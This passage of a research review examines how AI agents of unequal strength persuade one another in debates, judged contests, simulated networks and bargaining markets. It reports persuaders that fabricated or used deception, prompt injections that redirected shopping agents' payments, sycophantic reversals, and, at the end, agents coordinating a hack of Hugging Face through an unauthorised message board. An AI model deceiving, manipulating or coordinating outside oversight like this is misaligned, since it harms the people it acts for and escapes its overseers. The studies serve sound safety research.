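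Where these results concern what the persuader writes, they should also apply to model listeners. An incoherent message is unlikely to persuade anyone, and later training or a new prompt changes the persuader's arguments regardless of who reads them. But the results cannot be used to determine how susceptible a particular model is, or whether a weaker model is easier to persuade than a stronger one. A model can read 300 words without getting tired, so length may affect models and people for different reasons. The fading effect in the quiz could occur only if the agent remembers earlier questions.

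### What a claim about stronger persuaders must specify

Anyone who claims that stronger models persuade better needs to name the task and say how the researchers treated refusals. Five of the seven academic papers behind the nine tests do not mention refusals, so their readers cannot tell whether a model scored low because it persuaded poorly or because it refused to try.

The claim must also state the listener's starting belief. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI outperformed human persuaders by 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to a policy and by 3.7 points among those who began fairly supportive, perhaps because supporters had less room to move. In Zaman and colleagues' debates, the jurors' initial views influenced the outcome four times as much as the next most important factor, the persuader's incentive.

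The character the listener plays affects how persuaders rank, even when the same model plays every character. In the Reduce Meat test, GPT-4.1-mini played one character who was easy to persuade and one who was hard to persuade, and the two rankings of persuaders correlated at −0.30. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with Claude Haiku 4.5 in two other tests had less effect, and the old and new rankings correlated at 0.77 and 0.83.

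Finally, a claim about persuasiveness must include the number of turns. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was more persuasive than a single message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

The Subjective Opinion result is that, in seven-message conversations about social and political claims, models with higher general ability moved GPT-4.1-mini further towards the claim. Movement was measured as a share of the maximum possible from GPT-4.1-mini's starting rating, and refusals counted as zero.

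## Groups of unequal agents: debates, judges and networks

In a one-to-one test, the persuadee hears one argument and no other agent rebuts it. In a group, another agent may rebut a claim that the persuadee would not have recognized as false. But several weak agents that share an error can also outvote a stronger one or press it until it gives in. Researchers have mainly studied three arrangements.

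| Arrangement | Whom an agent hears | Who can answer back | How the group decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team debate | Every other agent | Every agent, in the next round | Majority vote |
| Advocates before a judge | The judge hears two advocates with opposite positions | The other advocate, if the rules allow replies | The judge's verdict |
| Network | The agents it follows, and posts that others pass on | Any agent, and sometimes a rival persuader | No joint decision |

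### Mixed teams in debate

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, had groups of three agents debate questions with known answers. Each agent first answered alone, then in each of two further rounds saw the others' answers and reasoning and answered again. The majority answer at the end counted as the group's. The agents were copies of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which alone scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU.

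The table gives each group's percentage accuracy before and after debate. The first figure is the accuracy of a majority vote on the agents' initial answers. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
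| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
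| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Debate lowered accuracy in 15 of the 21 results for mixed groups, including eight of the nine where two copies of a stronger model debated with one weaker model. The groups with two copies of GPT-4o-mini lost at most 2.2 points, and the standard errors are about 1 to 3 points, so those losses may be due to chance. The clearer losses, of 7 to 8 points, came when one Mistral, the weaker model, joined two Llamas. Mistral probably caused only about half of that loss, because three Llamas debating among themselves lost about 4 points.

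Debate looks worse when the group is compared with its best member. Mixed groups that included GPT-4o-mini scored below that model alone in 14 of 15 results. The exception was a group of two GPTs and a Llama, which scored 1.4 points above it on GSM8K. A developer with access to GPT-4o-mini would have lost almost nothing by using it alone, and would have paid for fewer calls.

The losses arose because more agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Most agents that started wrong stayed wrong. The balance got worse in the second round, when some agents that had kept a correct answer in the first round gave it up. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when neither of the other two agents shared it.

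Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. The agents abandoned correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. This is evidence against the idea that the agents knew the right answer and were merely being agreeable, though an imaginary payoff mentioned in a prompt is a weak incentive.

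Debate did best on mathematics, where four of the seven mixed groups improved, and worst on commonsense questions, where none did. One plausible reason is that an agent can check a peer's arithmetic line by line, but has little to check when a peer says which of five everyday phrases fits best.

### Should one strong agent yield to two weaker ones?

Even the strongest agent in a group is sometimes right to defer to the majority. Suppose an agent answers 82.6% of four-option questions correctly, as GPT-4o-mini does on MMLU, and then learns that two peers agree on a different answer from its own. Assume that wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options.

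If the two peers are each right 55.6% of the time, like Llama, and err independently, they both choose a particular wrong option with probability (0.444/3)² = 0.022 and both choose the right one with probability 0.556² = 0.309. The case in which the strong agent is right then has weight 0.826 × 0.022 = 0.018, and the case in which the peers are right has weight (0.174/3) × 0.309 = 0.018. So when two Llamas agree on an answer that differs from GPT's, the two answers are almost equally likely to be right.

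| Peers that agree on a different answer | Chance that the strong agent is right | Chance that the peers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Two Llamas with independent errors | 47% | 46% |
| Two Llamas that always make the same errors | 71% | 19% |
| Two Mistrals with independent errors | 76% | 13% |

In the remaining cases, all three are wrong. The middle row is probably closer to the truth than the first, since two copies of one model tend to share their mistakes, and agents that have read each other's answers are even less independent. So a strong agent should usually keep its answer when two copies of a much weaker model disagree with it. To apply this rule, it would need to know which models its peers are and how well they score. The agents in Wynn and colleagues' debates didn't have this information.

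A strong agent also has more to lose from being too easily moved. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, write an agent's accuracy after hearing its peers as

accuracy after = p × R + (1 − p) × U

where p is its accuracy alone, R the share of right answers it keeps and U the share of wrong answers it corrects. Suppose an agent keeps three-quarters of its right answers. The table shows how many of its errors it must correct to break even.

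| Accuracy alone | Right answers lost, per 100 questions | Share of errors it must correct to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 17% |
| 60% | 15 | 38% |
| 80% | 20 | 100% |
| 90% | 22.5 | Impossible, as it makes only 10 errors |

Willingness to yield helps a weak agent but can make a strong one worse. Developers who want a mixed team to benefit from discussion should therefore make its stronger members harder to persuade, which is roughly what Persuasion-Balanced Training achieved in pairs of agents.

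### Peer pressure without arguments

Agents in a debate see both their peers' answers and the reasons for them, so the results above mix persuasion with conformity. Song and colleagues isolated conformity by using scripted peers that gave answers without reasons. They first recorded a model's own answer to each question, then presented the question as one round of a quiz, showing the model a history of earlier rounds and the peers' answers to the current round. The peers either repeated the model's own answer or gave a different one.

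The history showed how often the peers had agreed with the model, from never to always. The next table shows how that history affected Qwen2.5 14B when the peers disagreed with it in the current round. If the model was right, the peers gave the wrong answer that it considered least plausible, and if it was wrong, they gave the correct answer.

| Peers' past agreement with the model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Difference |
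|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 26.4% | 67.1% | 41 points |
| Always | 48.8% | 72.5% | 24 points |

Peers that had previously agreed with the model had more influence on it, both toward right answers and toward wrong ones, but they mainly made it give up right answers. It abandoned nearly half of its right answers for ones it had ranked last. Agreement is also a poor measure of a peer's reliability, because a peer that copied all of the model's mistakes would have a perfect record of agreement.

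Larger models resisted somewhat better. Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model kept 74% of its right answers, while its 3-billion-parameter model kept 67%. Training did not remove the problem. With the most accurate reinforcement learning method that Song and colleagues tried, models averaged 65.6% accuracy alone and 60.7% with peers.

A model can also resist persuasion simply because it tends to keep its original answer. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models diagnosed plants from photographs, debated their diagnoses and could then revise them. The table shows how often each model's reasoning was cited as the cause when another model changed its diagnosis.

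| Pair of models | First model changed the second's verdict | Second model changed the first's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-VL | 882 times | 145 times |
| Grok-4.20-Fast and Qwen-VL | 324 times | 10 times |
| Grok-4.20-Fast and GPT-4.1 | 122 times | 17 times |

Grok revised its verdict in 1.3% of cases, although it was among the least accurate of the three. It changed the other models' verdicts 446 times, while they changed its verdict 27 times. An agent that never changes its answer presents the same answer in every round, which gives it more influence over a majority vote than its accuracy justifies. These counts also depend on how often each pair of models disagreed, so they are not persuasion rates. In addition, an agent's account of why it changed its mind may be inaccurate.

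### Two advocates and a judge

In a second arrangement, two debaters defend opposite answers, and a separate judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. AI safety researchers have studied this form of debate as a way for people or weaker models to supervise more capable systems.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two debaters read a short story and defend different answers to a question about it. The judge saw the debate but not the story. When Khan and colleagues selected debaters for their success at persuading the judge, without rewarding them for being right, the judge chose the correct answer more often. These debaters faced an opponent, unlike the trained persuaders that learned to fabricate, which may explain why the two findings seem to conflict.

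Opposition helps in two separate ways, which a simple model can show. The Elo system, which chess players use, gives each player a rating, and a player with a lead of D points has an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Suppose that defending the true answer is worth 100 points, because the evidence is on that side.

| Debaters | How often the judge is right |
|---|---|
| Equally skilled | 64% |
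| Defender of the false answer is 200 points stronger | 36% |
| Defender of the true answer is 200 points stronger | 85% |
| One is 200 points stronger, and chance decides who defends the truth | 60% |
| Equally skilled, and the truth is worth 200 points | 76% |

When the debaters are equally skilled, their skill cancels out and only the advantage of arguing for the truth remains. This protects the judge from a skilled liar, but it doesn't explain why better debaters would make the judge more accurate. If both gained 200 points, the judge would still be right 64% of the time. Accuracy rises only if skill also increases the advantage of arguing for the truth, as in the last row. This could happen if better debaters are more likely to find a passage that refutes a false claim, since there is no such passage to find against a true one.

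Later evidence for this is thin. Reedi's bachelor's thesis, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, repeated the story debates with prompts that evolved over 20 generations. Prompts that won more debates survived, and a language model wrote variations on them. In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a prompt's Elo rating and the accuracy of the resulting verdicts was 0.89. But that test used only ten questions, and the prompts included a group that Reedi had deliberately evolved to be inept. Much of the correlation may simply reflect that incompetent debaters do not help a judge. In a longer run with 100 questions, prompts based on rational argument led for most of the contest, but prompts based on deception overtook them in the last two generations.

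Debate protects the judge much less when the two sides are unequal or cannot reply to each other. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025), one agent calmly stated a true answer while another vigorously defended a falsehood. The debate had a single round, so the truthful agent could not respond. In each debate, one of five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters served as both debaters and the judge. The judge often chose the falsehood, often with high confidence. The debaters were equally able, so a difference in how forcefully they were instructed to argue was enough to mislead the judge.

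### Judges that cannot tell which argument is better

The theory of debate assumes that a judge that hears both sides can recognise the stronger case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested this with 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The real judges had disagreed on every case, so neither outcome was clearly wrong. Four models of varying persuasiveness, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, wrote arguments for both sides of each case. The 20 judges were different models, or the same model with more or less reasoning. Each judge read one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and decided the case.

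Because every advocate appeared at random on both sides, a judge that decided only on the merits would rule for each about half the time. With all 20 judges, the stronger advocate won more often than that, averaging between 58% and 70% of cases depending on the judge. The first column of figures below shows the stronger advocate's win rate in the pairing with the largest gap between the two advocates' success.

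Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests to find out why some judges were harder to sway. In one, they reversed the order of the two sides. In the other, the judge first decided the case from the facts alone and then, in a fresh prompt, read a single argument for the side it had rejected.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate | Verdicts changed by reversing the order | Verdicts changed by a single opposing argument |
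|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Magistral Small | 72% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

(For Gemini, the last two columns come from version 3.1, because Google had withdrawn the earlier one.)

GPT-5-nano is one of the most easily led judges in the last column, although it looks like the most independent in the first. With two advocates, its verdict changed in 58% of cases when only the order changed, which is no steadier than tossing a coin. It mostly failed to distinguish the better advocate from the worse one, so it did not favour the better one. Gemini also gave the better advocate a fairly small advantage, but it rarely changed its verdict in either of the other tests, so it seems to have judged independently.

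DeepSeek-chat failed in a different way. Its verdicts were fairly consistent when the order changed, but it sided with the stronger advocate 90% of the time, whichever party that advocate represented. Such a judge would decide cases on their merits only if the advocates were evenly matched.

So a second advocate protects a weak judge from being led in one direction, but it doesn't make the judge able to choose well. The cases had no agreed answers, so the experiment measures how far judges can be swayed, not how often they are right. The advocates also didn't see each other's arguments, and a round of replies might have helped the weaker judges by pointing out the flaws they missed.

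Better legal arguments explained a small part of the advocates' success. Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against itself, and gave one copy a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, but by small margins. GPT-4o gained more from the summary than GPT-5.1 did, as we would expect if weaker advocates do worse partly because they overlook good points.

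In the one-sided test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its larger reasoning budget changed 11% of its verdicts after reading the opposing argument in a fresh prompt, but 55% when a user presented the same argument in reply to its original verdict. By contrast, Gemma changed its answer less often when it could see its earlier answer in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy towards the user. Another advantage of including two opposed advocates in the prompt is that the model has no single user's view to agree with.

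### One persuader in a network

In the third arrangement, most agents never hear from each other directly. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes simulated social networks in which agents post, comment, like and repost. The connections came from five real Twitter networks with 18 to 42 members each. In half of the runs, one agent tried to persuade the others to agree with a policy statement. In the other half, a second persuader argued the opposite. The experiment used 55 statements and four models, with two repetitions of each combination, for a total of 4,400 runs of ten rounds each.

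All the agents in a run used the same model, so the study does not compare strong persuaders with weak ones. The persuader's advantage was its position as the most-followed agent in the network, so the experiment shows how far influence can spread when agents have equal ability.

After every round, each persuadee answered a multiple-choice question about the statement, with seven options scored from 0 (full opposition) to 6 (full support). Its belief is the average score, weighted by the probability that the model gave to each option and divided by 6 to run from 0 to 1. An agent that gives a probability of 0.5 to each of the fourth and fifth options has a belief of (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4) / 6 = 0.58.

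With one persuader, 69% to 83% of the agents in the four sparser networks moved towards it by at least 0.1, depending on the model. In the densest network, only 22% to 52% did. Agents there follow more peers, and each sees only a limited number of posts per round, so the persuader's posts may have faced more competition. But the sample included only one dense network, so something else about that network could be the cause.

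When a second, equally able persuader argued the opposite side, average beliefs ended close to the model's view of the statement outside the network, so the model's initial leaning decided the outcome. With GPT-4o, the share of agents that finished opposed to the statement rose from 4.5% to 25.5%. More than half of the agents started out neutral and swung back and forth, about three times as many as with one persuader.

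### Direct and passed-on influence

An agent could see a persuader's message directly or after another agent had reposted, quoted or rephrased it. The study estimated the influence of each route by relating the change in an agent's belief in each round to the number of messages it had seen by that route. The table shows the results with two persuaders, in thousandths of the belief scale per message. Positive numbers are movements towards supporting the statement.

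| Message seen | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter, direct | +5.5 | +4.2 | +2.5 | +3.1 |
| Opponent, direct | −6.9 | −5.5 | −3.7 | −5.0 |
| Supporter, passed on | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Opponent, passed on | −1.7 | −2.2 | −0.4 | −5.3 |

These effects add up over ten rounds. An agent saw about 50 direct messages from each side, and these were associated with a total movement of 0.16 to 0.26 towards the supporter and 0.22 to 0.32 towards the opponent. The opponent's passed-on messages were associated with a movement of 0.015 to 0.053, usually about a tenth as much. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, a message from the opponent had as much effect second-hand as first-hand.

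Passing an argument on therefore usually weakened it, as it did for factual questions in the chains of three or four models. Relayed arguments still matter to anyone who monitors such a system, because an agent that nobody instructed to persuade can spread a persuader's position. Reading the messages would reveal little of this, since only 0.18% of the persuadees' messages announced a reversal of opinion and 12.4% announced a softening.

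With a single persuader, the number of messages an agent saw hardly predicted how far it moved. None of the estimates exceeded 0.7 thousandths, and they differed in sign between models. This is surprising, since beliefs moved most in those runs. If nearly all the agents saw plenty of the persuader's posts, a few more or fewer may have made no difference. But all 4,400 runs included at least one persuader, and the experimenters had set each agent's starting belief according to its place in the network. Some of the movement might have happened without a persuader, as agents drifted away from their assigned beliefs.

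### Numbers against strength

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, varied both the number of misleading agents and the strength of agents in one experiment. One agent made the final decision after reading the answers and reasons of five peers. Zero to five of these peers had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. The questions all had known answers and covered social bias, academic subjects and the choice of software tools.

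Most of the deciding models coped with one or two misleading peers but lost accuracy sharply when there were three. When all five peers were misleading, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. More capable models held out better against a misleading minority, but their accuracy fell more steeply once most peers were misleading. A reasoning model was similarly vulnerable.

An agent that simply followed the majority would behave the same way, since three misleading peers outnumber two honest ones. That policy is reasonable for an agent with no reason to suspect its peers. In this design, each misleading peer replaces an honest one, so accuracy falls partly because the agent hears more bad arguments and partly because it hears fewer good ones.

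The strength of the misleading peers also affected accuracy. Ko and colleagues kept the number of misleading peers at three and changed the model that wrote their arguments. Qwen2.5 7B became less accurate when the misleading peers used the 14B version instead of the 7B. The 14B model became more accurate when its misleading peers used the 7B version. The deciding agent did not know which models had written the arguments, so the difference must come from the arguments.

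A single misleading peer could compensate for the lack of others by writing a longer argument. When its argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5 7B lost 3 to 4 points on the bias questions. Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points on questions where the text gave enough information to answer, and almost nothing where the correct answer was that nobody could tell. The stronger model was also more sensitive to style. Appeals to expertise or logic lowered its accuracy further than three plainly written wrong arguments did, but hardly affected the smaller model.

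The number of agents on each side matters much more in some of the three arrangements than in others. It matters most in team debate, because every agent's answer counts equally in each round and in the final vote. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% on MMLU when working alone, but a group made up of it and two Llamas scored only 68.0% after debate. Debates before a judge are designed to give each side the same number of advocates, so any difference in the advocates' ability affects the verdict. In a network, one well-placed agent can persuade most of the others if no agent opposes it, but a single opponent of equal ability is enough to stop it.

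A peer's general ability only roughly predicts how much it will influence other agents. In several of Ko and colleagues' tasks, three misleading peers running Qwen2.5 14B harmed the performance of a Qwen agent more than three running GPT-4o did. Ko and colleagues suggest that a model is more easily convinced by arguments that resemble its own writing. Members of a team built from one model family tend to share errors, and if this suggestion is right, they are also more easily persuaded by them.

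## Unequal agents in markets and in real use

When two agents discuss a factual question, the weaker one often gains by yielding, because both want the right answer. But when they bargain over a price, every dollar one side saves comes from the other, so a weak agent that yields too readily costs its owner money, and the owner may never find out.

### Prices between strong and weak agents

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and property. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with five different buyer budgets, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations. Both agents received the retail price, but only the seller received the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated.

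To estimate the financial cost of using a weaker agent, Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three older or smaller models as weak ones. They compared 39 cases in which all seven pairings reached a deal.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail price | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
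| Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Weak sellers lost much more than weak buyers. The last column shows the price paid, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as the seller earning less, and profit falls much further than price. One of their products is a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596. The seller makes about $3,750 at the baseline discount but only about $715 at the discount GPT-3.5 gave, so a price 12% lower removes 81% of the profit. A buyer represented by GPT-3.5 would pay about $840 more for the car than one represented by DeepSeek-R1.

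The weak seller's loss depends little on the strong buyer's skill. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers, compared with 14.9 points between sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. GPT-3.5 gave large discounts to almost any buyer, much as some persuadees in the one-to-one experiments yielded to almost any persuader.

Higher prices did not always mean higher profits. GPT-4o-mini had the largest margin per sale but closed few deals, while GPT-4.1 balanced margin with the number of deals and made 13.3 times GPT-3.5's total profit. The agents had no human owners, so the experiment cannot show whether owners on the losing side would have noticed.

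### A market for employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real owners and real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees were each given $100 to spend and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. Their agents then traded on the company's Slack for a week without consulting them.

Four versions of the market ran at the same time. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees actually exchanged goods in only one version, an all-Opus market with 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The comparison between models therefore comes from deals that agents agreed to but nobody carried out.

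| Outcome | Advantage of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 7 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good. The average price across all four markets was $20.05, so the price gaps are about 12% to 13% of a typical deal. Anthropic randomly assigned the models but could not do the same for the deals. It warns that Opus may have found better opportunities, so the price figures may overstate its bargaining skill. Anthropic reports an average price of $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. This gap is about twice as large as the others, but it doesn't compare the same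 items.

After the trading, employees rated the outcomes of all four markets without knowing which model had represented them. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their outcome with Opus and 11 preferred their outcome with Haiku.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are less informative. With 28 people, a 17 to 11 split is compatible with a true rate of preference for Opus from about 43% to 79%. People also ranked whole sets of goods, so one well-chosen item could outweigh a few dollars lost on the others.

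### How a small gap adds up

A gap of $2.45 is hard to see in a single purchase because prices vary for many other reasons. Suppose this other variation has a standard deviation of $10 and is independent across purchases. The expected total loss grows in proportion to the number of purchases, while the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of that number.

| Purchases | Expected extra cost of the weaker agent | Random variation in total cost |
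|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.45 | $10 |
| 10 | $24.50 | $32 |
| 100 | $245 | $100 |
| 1,000 | $2,450 | $316 |

After about 17 purchases, the total loss is as large as the random variation, and after 100 it is clearly larger. The 95% interval for the $2.45 loss per purchase runs from roughly $0.50 to $4.40, so the loss over 100 purchases could be anything from about $50 to $440.

Owners may not notice that a weaker agent is overpaying, even when the total is large. They see what their agent paid but not what a stronger one would have paid, and those who have only used one agent have no basis for comparison. A company that makes thousands of purchases could find out by giving a random sample of them to a different model. Most individuals make too few purchases for such a test to be very informative.

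### False claims in a marketplace

Agents that shop for people also have to choose between sellers, and a dishonest seller can try to influence that choice. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, question the businesses' agents and pay for an order. Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as fake awards, invented reviews and warnings about food poisoning at competitors. Other descriptions contained prompt injections, which are commands disguised as instructions from the system's operator.

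Models differed sharply in how well they resisted manipulation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any tactic, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was affected only by the strongest prompt injection. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B often sent every payment to the manipulative business after a prompt injection. Fake awards and reviews also won extra payments from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. The exact ranking is uncertain because Microsoft's own summary of *Magentic Marketplace* names the older Sonnet 4 as the model that resisted every tactic.

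In the restaurant market, GPT-OSS-20B got better results for its customers than GPT-4o did, but it was especially vulnerable to fake awards and reviews. The researchers wrote the manipulative text in advance, so the test measures how susceptible the buyers were to that text, not how well a strong seller could persuade them by arguing. Prompt injection isn't persuasion in the strict sense, because it gives the buyer no reason to prefer the business. The agents also had no scores for each business's past honesty, and such scores might have helped them spot some of the false claims.

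Buying agents also lost money when no one was manipulating them. Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, so a business could beat its competitors by replying faster, even if its agent was weak at persuasion. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit (the value of what they got minus the price) fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 (using minimal reasoning) and only 4% with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists led some agents to contact unsuitable businesses and then accept an early, poor offer.

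### Persuasion, planning or arithmetic?

A stronger agent may get a better price because it argues more convincingly, plans better (for example, by opening with a more ambitious offer), or avoids arithmetic mistakes that the weaker agent makes. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on these causes, from 9,840 negotiations over wholesale contracts. The buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low, and the seller doesn't. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and both are told how much value each loses with every round of delay.

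Part of the study paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini in both roles. The table shows the buyer's share of the combined profit.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini sells | 52.3% | 41.9% |

The stronger model did better as both buyer and seller. Its advantage as a buyer was about 10 points against the weaker seller but less than 3 against the stronger one. In the mixed pairs, GPT-5.2 made an average of $931 as the seller, and GPT-5-mini made $680.

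Planning accounts for at least some of the advantage. As the seller, GPT-5.2 held out for an average of 2.46 rounds before agreement, compared with 2.03 for GPT-5-mini. In a similar example from *Project Deal*, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. Haiku asked $40 and accepted $35. A higher opening price and several interested buyers were enough to get Opus the higher price without better arguments.

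Bargaining tone seems to have mattered less. Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not pay significantly less or sell significantly more. They did sell at higher prices, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. This is only weak evidence that persuasion had no effect, since aggressive messages are not necessarily persuasive.

Arithmetic errors are a serious problem for weak models. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself, so no stronger agent could talk it into a bad deal. GPT-4o-mini still reached deals that lost money for one side 36% of the time, compared with 0% for the three strongest models. In 109 of the 138 loss-making deals across all models, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. Liang and Xu note that an agent might also calculate the loss correctly and then ignore its instruction to refuse.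 In either case, software that checks the profit before the agent signs would prevent the loss without having to make the agent harder to persuade.

Weak agents also give away information. Zhu and colleagues found that some buyers revealed their maximum budget when the seller simply asked, despite instructions not to. Some sellers then quoted a price near that budget, above the retail price, and the buyer accepted.

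Words do affect the outcome, however. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers in negotiations between two copies of GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. With Google's two stronger models, the change favoured the seller. But these negotiations were between identical models, so they cannot show how much of a stronger model's advantage comes from its messages. Researchers could test this by running the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini pairings again with numbers only, and then again with a profit calculator for both sides. Any advantage that remained under both conditions would have to come from planning. In Zhu and colleagues' study, bargaining ability correlated at 0.93 with a test of general knowledge and at 0.87 with one of mathematics, but these correlations cannot show where the advantage comes from, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other.

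General strength is a poor guide to how agents from different developers will split a profit. Liang and Xu paired the leading models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. As a seller, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27% of the profit on average, compared with 43% for GPT-5.2 and 48% for Gemini 3 Pro. Yet when each model bargained with a copy of itself, Qwen3-Max reached 98.7% of the largest possible combined profit, slightly more than GPT-5.2's 98.2%. The instructions mattered more than the model. In the mixed GPT pairs, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% to 67%, depending on which side was told that delay would cost it more.

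These results complicate a remedy discussed in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), which is to certify agents so that people's agents deal only with others of similar capability. Certification based on general tests would have rated Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3 Pro as roughly equal, but Gemini took 79% of the profit when it bought from Qwen. Matching agents fairly would require testing how well each one bargains in the role it will play.

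### Agents in the open

Moltbook, a social network built for AI agents, lets researchers observe agents outside experiments. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents there interacted often but had little influence on each other. They did not adapt to feedback or to the agents they talked to, and none became a lasting influencer. But in simulated networks, a single persuader with the most followers changed the opinions of most other agents. Those simulations measured opinions with direct questions, while the Moltbook study looked at the content of posts, which may stay much the same even when an agent would answer a question differently.

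*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month, found that they did respond to one another in some ways. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their posts drifted away from their declared personalities. Threads that began with hostile posts had more conflict in later replies. None of this shows one agent adopting another's view, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to.

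Neither study can compare strong agents with weak ones, because a post does not reliably reveal which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of Moltbook, cites a report by the security company Wiz whose title describes the site as a network that "any human can control".

Agents of similar strength can also coordinate. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI agents used an unauthorised shared message board in July 2026 to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents on the board at about 1,200.

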